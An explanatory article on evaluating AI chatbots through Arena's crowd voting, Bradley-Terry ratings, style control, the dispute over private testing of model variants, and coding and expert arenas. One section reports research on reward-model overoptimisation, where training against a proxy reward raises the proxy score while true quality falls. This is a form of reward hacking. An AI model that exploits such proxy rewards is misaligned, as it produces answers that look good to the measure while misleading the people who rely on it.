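# Expert panels, task-specific arenas and rubrics as successors to open crowd voting on AI answers

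## What is crowd preference voting, and what does headroom mean?

Crowd preference voting is a way of comparing AI chatbots in which ordinary users say which of two answers they prefer. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Many prompts have no answer key, because two sensible people can want different things from, for example, a cover letter. Voting doesn't need one, since users choose between answers instead of scoring them. Since 2023 the best-known public ranking of language models has been based on open crowd voting, in which any visitor to a website compares two anonymous answers to a prompt of their own. AI companies also use such comparisons to train their models.

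As the models improved, critics began to doubt the rankings, as in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Evaluators have since tried panels of domain experts, voting sites limited to particular tasks, and rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer. The value of these methods depends on how much headroom, or room for improvement, each kind of judgement leaves. Headroom has three senses, and a kind of judgement can have headroom in one sense and none in another.

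### One vote, from prompt to ranking

Researchers from several universities, including UC Berkeley and Stanford, opened the website, Arena, as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. The announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), reported about 4,700 votes on nine models. By June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

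A visitor types a prompt, such as a request for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site picks a new pair of models each time and shows their answers side by side, labelled only A and B. If the choice is hard, the visitor can continue the conversation with both. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

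Voters say only which answer is better, without giving a score or a reason. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses this method because it is hard to set one consistent grading rubric for so many different voters.

The vote then becomes one line in a very long table: model A, model B, outcome. From the whole table Arena fits a Bradley-Terry score for each model, a number chosen so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. If A leads B by d points, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

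P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 300 to every score would not change them. The scores are around 1000 because chess ratings are, and Arena calls that rescaling "purely cosmetic". Smaller leads work out as follows.

| Lead in points | Predicted win rate | Votes needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|
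| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

The last column uses a standard sampling calculation to give the number of direct, tie-free votes between the two models at which the expected lead just exceeds a 95% margin of error. Gaps on a leaderboard are smaller than they look. *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, listed GPT-4-Turbo first with 1217 points and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 1112. By the formula, voters would still prefer the weaker model's answer about 35 times in 100.

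The more surprising a vote is, the harder it pulls on the scores, because its pull equals the outcome minus the prediction. If A leads by 100 points, the prediction is 0.64, so a win counts 0.36 in A's favour and a loss counts 0.64 against it. LMSYS treats a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a tie here counts 0.14 against A and draws the two scores together. The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after each game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS switched to fitting all votes at once because a fixed model, unlike a chess player, does not improve or decline over time.

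Draws are common enough for their treatment to matter. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena contests, of which roughly 30–40% were draws. In a sample of 3,000 contests whose prompts were rated by the language model GPT-4.1, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference, which suggests that a draw is often better evidence about the prompt than about the models. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made them slightly better at predicting outcomes, by 0.5 to 3% in relative terms on average.

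A "both are bad" vote fits the arithmetic even less well, because each contest counts only as a result between its two models. A visitor who finds both answers useless therefore cannot lower both scores.

Each score also has a margin of error. Since November 2025, Arena has displayed a rank spread beside each score, showing the best and worst rank the margins of error allow. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

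### How comparisons train a chatbot

Preference training uses the same kind of comparison to change a model instead of ranking it. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Training adjusts it to give higher rewards to the answers people chose than to the ones they rejected. The mathematics is again Bradley and Terry's, applied to single answers instead of whole chatbots. The predicted chance that people prefer answer y to answer z is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))), where r(y) and r(z) are the rewards for the two answers.

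After that, training can continue without people. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make its InstructGPT models from GPT-3, with comparisons by its own labellers.

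Votes on the public site feed into this less directly. Arena shares some user feedback with model developers, according to its *How It Works*. In 2025, LMArena claimed that votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The company sells evaluations to those developers, so it has a financial interest in making that claim.

Some tasks can be scored without a model of human preferences. A computer can run a program against a suite of tests, or compare the solution of an equation with the known answer. A reward based on such an objective check is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The recipe uses both methods in sequence, with preference training first.

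*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, presents the change as a gain because it removes both the subjectivity of human comparisons and the cost of collecting them. But the method only suits some tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database. The email to the landlord has no test suite, and even in the listed areas an answer can pass a weak test without being correct.

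### Overoptimisation

A reward model estimates what people prefer, so training a language model against it also rewards answers that the reward model overrates by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on too long. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

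They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

For best-of-n the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. The constant α is the initial rate of gain, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the term βd becomes β log d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on more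 comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

No human judged an answer in these experiments, and the models date from 2022, so the exact numbers are only of historical interest. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the reference.

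Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much headroom extra comparisons add in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. When K exceeds log M, the number of comparisons limits the gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. They also used a gold model instead of people, and for their smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. Under either formula, more data of the same kind helps, but each equal gain takes many more comparisons than the last.

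### Three senses of headroom

For any signal of quality, whether a vote, an expert's mark or a score from a rubric, headroom can mean:

- ranking headroom: the signal can still tell strong models apart;
- quality headroom: judges still find fault with the best available answers;
- training headroom: optimising the signal further still makes answers better by an independent standard.

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether two medicines are safe together, and both give fluent answers that miss the same dangerous interaction. Visitors without medical training split their votes evenly, so the vote has no ranking headroom left on prompts like this one. A pharmacist would immediately fault both answers, so plenty of quality headroom remains. But the visitors' votes contain no information about the interaction, so training a chatbot against a reward model built from them would fix the error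 only by luck.

Voting can also produce a clear ranking when neither answer has anything wrong with it. If two models name Canberra as the capital of Australia, one in a single word and the other in a friendly sentence, voters may favour the sentence by a wide margin.

In real votes, too, voters' standards for quality have risen without changing how they rank models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. The rise in standards also held for individual voters followed over time, as far as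 a network address can identify a voter.

Quality headroom depends on the judge as well as the answer, and the judge's standard changes over time. Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a gap of about 220 rating points. But the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period. Those votes are two years old and today's models are much stronger, so the figures don't show how satisfied voters are now.

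Training headroom is the hardest of the three to observe because it requires a measurement other than the signal itself. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising well after the answers had begun to get worse.

### What a successor can change

When Zheng and colleagues launched the site, they compared it with older evaluation methods by question source, evaluator and metric, but they included no column for criteria. In open crowd voting, any visitor can write a prompt and choose between two answers, using standards they never state. A successor can separately change who judges, where the prompts come from, how answers are judged and what standards apply.

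- Who judges. Specialists can see faults that visitors miss, but there are fewer of them. A panel that manages 200 comparisons of two models can just about detect a lead of 50 points and has little chance with a lead of 10.
- On which prompts. A site can accept only coding tasks, say, or only hard questions. The finding that draws cluster on easy prompts is a reason to expect sharper rankings from harder ones.
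- In what form. A choice between two answers yields only a gap. A mark for each answer, or a test that each program must pass, can record that both have failed.
- By whose criteria. Chiang and colleagues avoided a grading rubric because their voters were too many and too various to share one. A dozen cardiologists might manage it, though their agreement needs testing too. Written criteria also move the decision about what counts from the voter to whoever writes the list, and a merit that the list leaves out earns nothing.

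## Has general crowd voting stopped telling strong models apart?

Critics of open crowd voting say that the best models' scores have bunched together, that the votes reward the wrong qualities, and that companies can game the ranking. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, voters who cared only about emojis could still strongly favor one model over another, and even if nobody gamed the ranking, careful voters could be evenly split between two models.

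### How close the top scores are

Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard of 22 November, using about 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, and the tenth-ranked model had 1,501. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer to the tenth-ranked model's about 54% of the time.

The gaps used to be much wider. The first three rows below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, and the last two from Arena's November leaderboard. The win rates and vote counts are calculated from the gaps, as in the previous section.

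| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | Predicted win rate | Direct votes needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's best model and Google's best | 205 | 76% | under 20 |
| 2025 edition of the report | First and last of the top four | about 97 | 64% | about 50 |
| March 2026 | First and last of the top four | 22 | 53% | about 960 |
| November 2026 | First and tenth model | 26 | 54% | about 690 |
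| November 2026 | First and second model | 7 | 51% | about 9,500 |

The rows don't form a strict series, because the March row takes one model per company, whereas the ten leading models in November came from three companies. More comparable figures also show the gaps narrowing. The top fifteen models spanned about 46 points in early 2026 and 34 in November. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2025 edition, put the gap between first and tenth place at 11.9% in one year and 5.4% in the next. Percentages are a poor unit for a scale with no natural zero, but at the scores of the time the gap fell from well over 100 points to well under 100.

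Some of the narrowing may come from a change in method. The March 2026 scores include a correction for answer style, but Stanford HAI does not say whether the scores behind the earlier 97-point gap did too.

Whether a small gap between models is meaningful depends on how many votes each has. By the usual sampling calculation, a model with 10,000 votes has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, and one with 40,000 votes has a margin of about 3.5. Two models with 10,000 votes each need to be about 10 points apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That many votes would be enough to separate Arena's first model from its tenth, but a 7-point lead could be due to chance.

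The real margins of error are somewhat wider. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to the most common kinds of battle, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena warned that this would widen the margins and produce more ties. Stanford HAI noted that the margins of many of the top fifteen models overlapped by early 2026.

Leads can be even smaller in narrower categories. For software prompts, Arena (2026) showed a lead of one point in November. Detecting that lead would take about 460,000 votes directly comparing the two models, and the whole category had only 3.1 million votes across all its models.

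In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a collection of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two was enough. This is a worst case, because they deliberately searched for the most damaging votes, and losing two at random would almost never change the leader. But a model with a comfortable lead would stay first even in the worst case, so first place in that collection was close to a tie.

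Bunched scores could mean the models have become equally good, or that voters no longer notice the differences. Stanford HAI treats the bunching as real convergence, but its other figures support this only in part. The top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, scored within about 4 percentage points of one another, while the top fifteen on a test of function calling, which requires a model to use external software tools, were spread across 21 points.

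Peter Gostev, who works with Arena's data, found a difference between models that barely shows in the votes. His conference talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) described a test of about 155 nonsense questions phrased in technical language. One asks how much of the variation in a software team's release schedule comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. A language model graded the replies, and Gostev also read many of them. The latest Claude models usually rejected the questions, while GPT and Gemini models went along with them about half the time. Yet in March 2026, the best models from Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena. Visitors rarely ask such questions, so they may have had little chance to see the difference.

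Votes still separate models easily further down the leaderboard. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, had 1,305 points in November, and the formula predicts that the leader would beat it 78 times in 100. The leader would beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at a hundredth of the leader's price, 63 times in 100. The ranking is almost no help in choosing between first and second place, but it can still help a buyer choose between a cheap model and an expensive one.

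### How often users reject both answers

The ranking does not use the information in a "both are bad" vote, but Gostev treats the share of such votes as a dissatisfaction rate. He counted only battles between two of the top 25 models, because contests between weak models would otherwise dominate the result. The rate was 17–20% before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, and to about 9% in early 2026, the latest period.

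Both answers are bad in 9% of pairs, but the share of single answers that are bad is probably higher. It would be 9% if the two models always failed on the same prompts, and about 30% if their failures were independent, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The true figure probably lies between the two, because some prompts are hard for every model. By the same reasoning, the older rate of 17–20% corresponds to somewhere between 17% and 45% of single answers. Models have improved on this measure but still have room to improve.

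Progress varied by subject:

- In mathematics, users rejected both answers 25–27% of the time at first, and the rate then fell steeply.
- Creative writing improved too, but less.
- Expert prompts, which Arena selects as harder, realistic tasks of the kind that specialists bring, left Gostev about 40,000 battles between top models. Within these, quantitative subjects such as physics had very high rates in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a sharp fall.
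- In medicine, finance and law, the expert curves were much flatter. Gostev suggested that developers had not focused on these fields, though he has no expertise in them and offered this only as a guess.
- For expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The fall was uneven. Prompts about computing on graphics chips went up and down, and Gostev found models poor at designing games: in his own attempts, the mechanics were incoherent and too easy.

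Gostev warned that the prompts had changed along with the models. People now ask for harder things than they did three years ago and expect more, so a rising dissatisfaction rate in one subject doesn't prove that models got worse at it. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that users rejected the answers of unchanged models more often over time. Harder prompts and higher expectations both raise the dissatisfaction rate, so its fall from about 20% to 9% probably understates how much the answers improved.

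But users may be satisfied with an answer whose errors they can't see, which creates an opposite bias. The votes alone don't show whether the flat curves in medicine and law reflect slow progress, harder questions, or users who can't judge the answers well in either period.

Comparisons with later data will need care. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and in May it began counting the votes. It keeps only the votes that pick a winner from these battles, so including them in the total will lower the "both are bad" rate even if users are no happier.

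Gostev also argues that a preference ranking can't stop separating models the way an exam can, because "there will always be one model better than the other". A Bradley-Terry score indeed has no maximum, unlike the score on a 100-question exam, but that doesn't guarantee a useful signal. If two answers are equally good, or differ only in an error that the voter can't see, one model will come out ahead only by chance. Even when voters do perceive a difference, Arena needs four times as many votes to detect it each time the gap halves. At some point, the differences that votes detect may also no longer be about quality.

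### What the votes reward

A voter may prefer an answer because it is longer or tidier. LMSYS introduced a correction for this in 2024, called style control. The idea is to let the statistics attribute part of a win to the style of the answer instead of crediting all of it to the model. For each battle, the site measures how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. It then fits

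P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + c·x)/400))

Here d is still the gap between the two models' scores, x is the difference in style, and c is the average number of points voters give per unit of x. If there are several style features, each has its own c and x.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, a lead of 70 points. If A's answers are longer, and the extra length is worth 35 points in the fit over all battles, A's lead shrinks to 35 points. Its predicted win rate against B with style held equal is then 55%.

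Arena has since adjusted for other biases in the same way. When it began counting battles from ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit.

Style control applies an average correction, so when a user wants detail and a longer answer may be better for that reason, it removes some of the credit for useful detail along with the credit for padding. The size of the effect also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style worked differently in its search arena and went back to the plain formula there while it studied the matter. The most important limitation is that counting style features such as bold phrases cannot show whether an answer is false.

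Surge AI's main criticism of the leaderboard is that voters reward false answers. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter chose an answer claiming that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The rectangular pan is nearly twice as large, with an area of 117 square inches compared with about 64. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge concludes that visitors skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive.

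The two examples are clear errors, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes or how it counted ties. A search for suspicious votes would find more disagreement than a random sample. If both the voter and the re-reader could choose only A or B, random guesses would disagree half the time, so a rate of 52% in a random sample would mean that the crowd's choices were no better than random by Surge's standard. If both could choose any of the four voting options, random guesses would disagree 75% of the time, and 52% would mean that the crowd and Surge partly agreed. Surge also gives no measurement to support the two-second figure.

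Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI developers labelling by selected and paid people, including experts, and unpaid votes compete with that service. A re-reader is also not always a better judge than the voter. A careful stranger can correct the person who asked about whether a pan is the right size, but that person knows more about which of two birthday poems suits a particular aunt.

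Arena has some quality control, although Surge says it has none. In July 2025, Arena tightened two filters. One limits how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. The other discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name, which removes less than 4%. In September 2025, the site began to drop votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. But these filters target careless or dishonest voters, so the vote of a sincere visitor who believes the claim about the cake pan still counts.

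### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, by citing its second place on Arena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that place, but Meta released a different version to the public. In an example from Surge, the tuned version was asked what time it was and gave a list of options with bold text and emojis, without answering. Meta disputed that it had tuned special variants to raise its ranking, according to Stanford HAI. The released Maverick ranks 260th on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

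The votes for the experimental version may have been sincere, but the ranking misled readers because the model they could download was not the one voters had liked.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, presents Maverick as part of a wider pattern. The researchers combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They disclose that Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

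Their main finding is that a company could privately test several unreleased variants under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each score depends partly on luck and the company keeps the highest. To show this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

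LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because two equal models had still received different scores by luck, and a company with private access could have published the higher one.

The larger dispute was over the size of the advantage. The researchers simulated it and gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and calculated an advantage of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

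A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. With 3,000 votes, luck alone typically moves a score by about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants would on average score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, the variants themselves must differ, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Most of that gain would be real, in that voters do prefer the chosen variant. LMArena defends this use of the site, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The chosen variant may be better or only more appealing to Arena's voters, depending on what those voters reward.

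The effect of luck also fades, as LMArena pointed out, because new votes after the release pull an inflated score back towards its true value. But the 11-point bias, which LMArena called minimal, is larger than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026. When the top scores are that close, the bias can decide which model leads.

On several other points the two sides were closer than they sounded:

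- Share of the data. The researchers wrote that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of Arena's data. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles. The researchers had counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Together their two figures come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.
- Access to private tests. The researchers called this an unstated policy for favoured companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the rules had not made this plain.
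- How often models appear. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, against a maximum of 3.3% for the small company Reka. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors better answers.
- Retired models. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had all but stopped appearing, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one of them halfway through changed the order of the rest. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

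The researchers' first demand was that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants. LMArena did not agree and kept its rule of publishing results only for models that the public can use. Since September 2025, it has instead marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. This helps correct for scores that were high by luck, but it does not stop a company from using the site to find the variant that voters like best.

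### Which headroom is left

With the number of votes Arena collects, crowd voting can barely distinguish neighbouring models at the very top of the general text leaderboard. It can still distinguish models that are 50 or 100 points apart. Harder prompts may also make the top models easier to distinguish, which is why Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert prompts in November 2025.

Top models still have room to improve. Even without expert judges, users reject both answers in about one in eleven battles between them, and in about one in eight when the prompt is an expert question about software.

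There is much less evidence on training headroom. The closest thing to a test is another experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena battles. The paper compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

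Training on data from the site made the model much better at the site's kind of prompt but no better at an exam. The researchers see a risk of overfitting, meaning that a model learns to do well on one test instead of gaining a general skill. Repeated prompts add to the risk, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, so a gain on it is not a gain in human votes.

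Neither reading settles the main question. Better conversation wouldn't obviously raise a general knowledge score, so a flat MMLU result doesn't show that the gain was empty. And the copies learned by imitating example answers, not by optimising a reward based on votes. A proper test would train a strong model to satisfy the crowd's preferences, then ask independent subject experts whether its answers had improved.

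## What do arenas for coding, web development and expert prompts add?

Few people can tell whether a program works by reading it, so coding arenas let people use the program before they vote. Arena Expert keeps the same voting method but counts only votes on difficult prompts. Both approaches tend to spread out the top models' scores, which makes the models somewhat easier to rank. It is less clear whether the models that rank highest are better or only suit a different taste.

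### Using the program before voting

LMArena opened WebDev Arena in December 2024. A visitor types a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", and two models each write a web application. Both applications run side by side, so the visitor can play a few moves in each before voting. When Arena reported more than 80,000 votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the ranking, winning 76% of its battles on average.

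Ties made up 26% of votes, compared with 35% on the general site. The 26% includes votes that both applications were bad, which made up 18% of all votes. Ordinary ties were therefore only about 8%, and people who didn't reject both applications picked a winner nine times in ten. Voters often rejected both because the code failed to run, for example when it relied on a software library that didn't exist. Running the applications made such faults obvious, though a reader could easily miss them in the code.

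*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where people compare two models' code by running it, in any of ten programming languages. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery, and both versions looked reasonable as text. When the code ran, one version showed a working grid of pictures and the other fell short. The researchers collected about 14,000 conversations in five months and ranked ten models on 4,731 votes, keeping only conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run. Most of the language models they used as judges agreed with the human votes more often when given the results of running the code, such as screenshots. This supports running code before judging it, but some gain in agreement was to be expected because the people had voted on the same running programs.

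In November 2025, LMArena launched Code Arena, a successor to WebDev Arena (InfoQ, *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*, 2025). Its models work as agents that plan, create and edit files, and fix their own mistakes over many steps, while the visitor watches the application take shape and can ask for changes. LMArena started this leaderboard from zero because votes from the old system would not have been comparable.

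The early Code Arena scores were much further apart than those on the general text leaderboard. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) showed the top four models within 37 points on 11 December and the fifth another 82 points behind. By 9 January, according to LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), the site had 95,449 votes on 34 models. The leader had 1,511 ± 10 points and the runner-up 1,481 ± 17. Those ranges don't overlap, even though the runner-up had only 1,647 votes. The seventh model was 79 points below the first, whereas the top fifteen on the text leaderboard spanned about 46 points in early 2026.

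Limiting the topic to software doesn't have this effect by itself. In November 2026, the top six models on Arena's general text leaderboard were within 23 points of one another. The top six on software prompts in the same text arena, where people mostly judge answers by reading them, were within 11. This software ranking is easy to confuse with Code Arena's web development ranking, which Arena still listed separately in October 2026, along with a newer Agent Arena for longer tasks. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, however, describes WebDev Arena as now part of the text arena.

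A coding arena also has to decide how models will deliver their code, which affects their scores. WebDev Arena told every model to write a single file using React and TypeScript, two common tools for building web pages, and Tailwind, a toolkit for styling them. In his blog post *WebDev Arena*, Willison remarked that the site was really a test of those three tools. Arena also made models fill in a fixed form with fields for the plan, the extra software needed and the code itself. When it compared the same models with and without the form, they scored between 13 and 89 points higher without it. The largest difference is greater than the gap between first and seventh place in Code Arena in January. WebDev Arena's scores therefore applied to one particular setup, and a different one could have changed the order of the models.

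### Choosing code inside an editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, that collects votes from programmers as they work. As the programmer types, the extension shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and the choice counts as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing.

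These voters have a stake in the result because the code they choose goes into their own project. They also know the surrounding code, which a visitor to a website may not. But the median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared, long enough to read a few lines but not to test them, so most votes reflect what looked right to someone who knew the project. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

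Speed was a bigger problem for the extension than for the general site. The extension waits for the slower model before showing both suggestions, so that people don't simply take the first to arrive, but people chose a suggestion less often the longer they waited. Chi and colleagues therefore paired fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

Chi and colleagues compared Copilot Arena's ranking with others using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 with the general Arena ranking, 0.62 with Arena's ranking for coding prompts, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three sets of fixed coding tests. They attribute the differences to the tasks. Only 40% of coding prompts on the general site included any existing code, and 2.6% involved filling a gap in it, while most of Copilot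 Arena's tasks involved filling such a gap.

Ten models are too few to measure such a correlation well. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also ranked ten models by human votes, notes that a correlation must exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By the usual formula, 0.62 is compatible with anything from no relation to a correlation of about 0.9. So Copilot Arena's ranking may differ greatly from the general site's, or only slightly.

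Votes in Copilot Arena give firmer evidence that the task matters. Chi and colleagues compared ordinary work on the visible or server side of an application with algorithm puzzles like those in coding competitions. In 31% of model pairs, the win rate differed by more than about 17 percentage points between the two kinds of task. It differed that much between Python and all other languages in only 7% of pairs. Puzzles made up 18% of the tasks, so a test of only puzzles could easily mislead someone choosing a coding assistant.

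The coding arenas of early 2025 also disagree with one another about the best models.

| Arena | What people do before choosing | Votes | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | Use two web applications | over 80,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 |
| BigCodeArena | Run, test and edit two programs | 4,731 | o3-mini, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Copilot Arena | Read two suggestions in their own code | 11,604 | DeepSeek Coder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Codestral |

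Each arena tested a different set of models, which explains part of the disagreement. But WebDev Arena and BigCodeArena both included o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranked them in opposite orders. Programming tools can't fully explain this, because Zhuo and colleagues found o3-mini strong in React as well. The orders could also differ because BigCodeArena's votes came from a much smaller group, including 15 recruited volunteers, or because its users had to complete at least two exchanges in each conversation.

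### How Arena picks expert prompts

Arena has separated difficult prompts from easy ones since it introduced its Hard Prompts category in May 2024. Li, Chiang and Dunlap had a language model check each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving (*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A prompt that met at least six counted as hard. About 20% of prompts qualified at first, and about a third did by November 2025.

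Arena Expert is stricter. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 checks whether each prompt, without the answers, shows expert reasoning or knowledge. About 5.5% of prompts qualify, and roughly seven in ten of those also count as hard. One expert prompt describes a railway accident in which a controller misunderstood the phrase "Clear on Main", and asks which communication problems and biases contributed. A question about removing algae from a home aquarium was classed as hard but not expert.

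A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields, which LMArena adapted from the US government's classification of jobs. A prompt can belong to one field, several or none. Software accounts for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25% and science for 17%. Eight of the larger fields have their own rankings.

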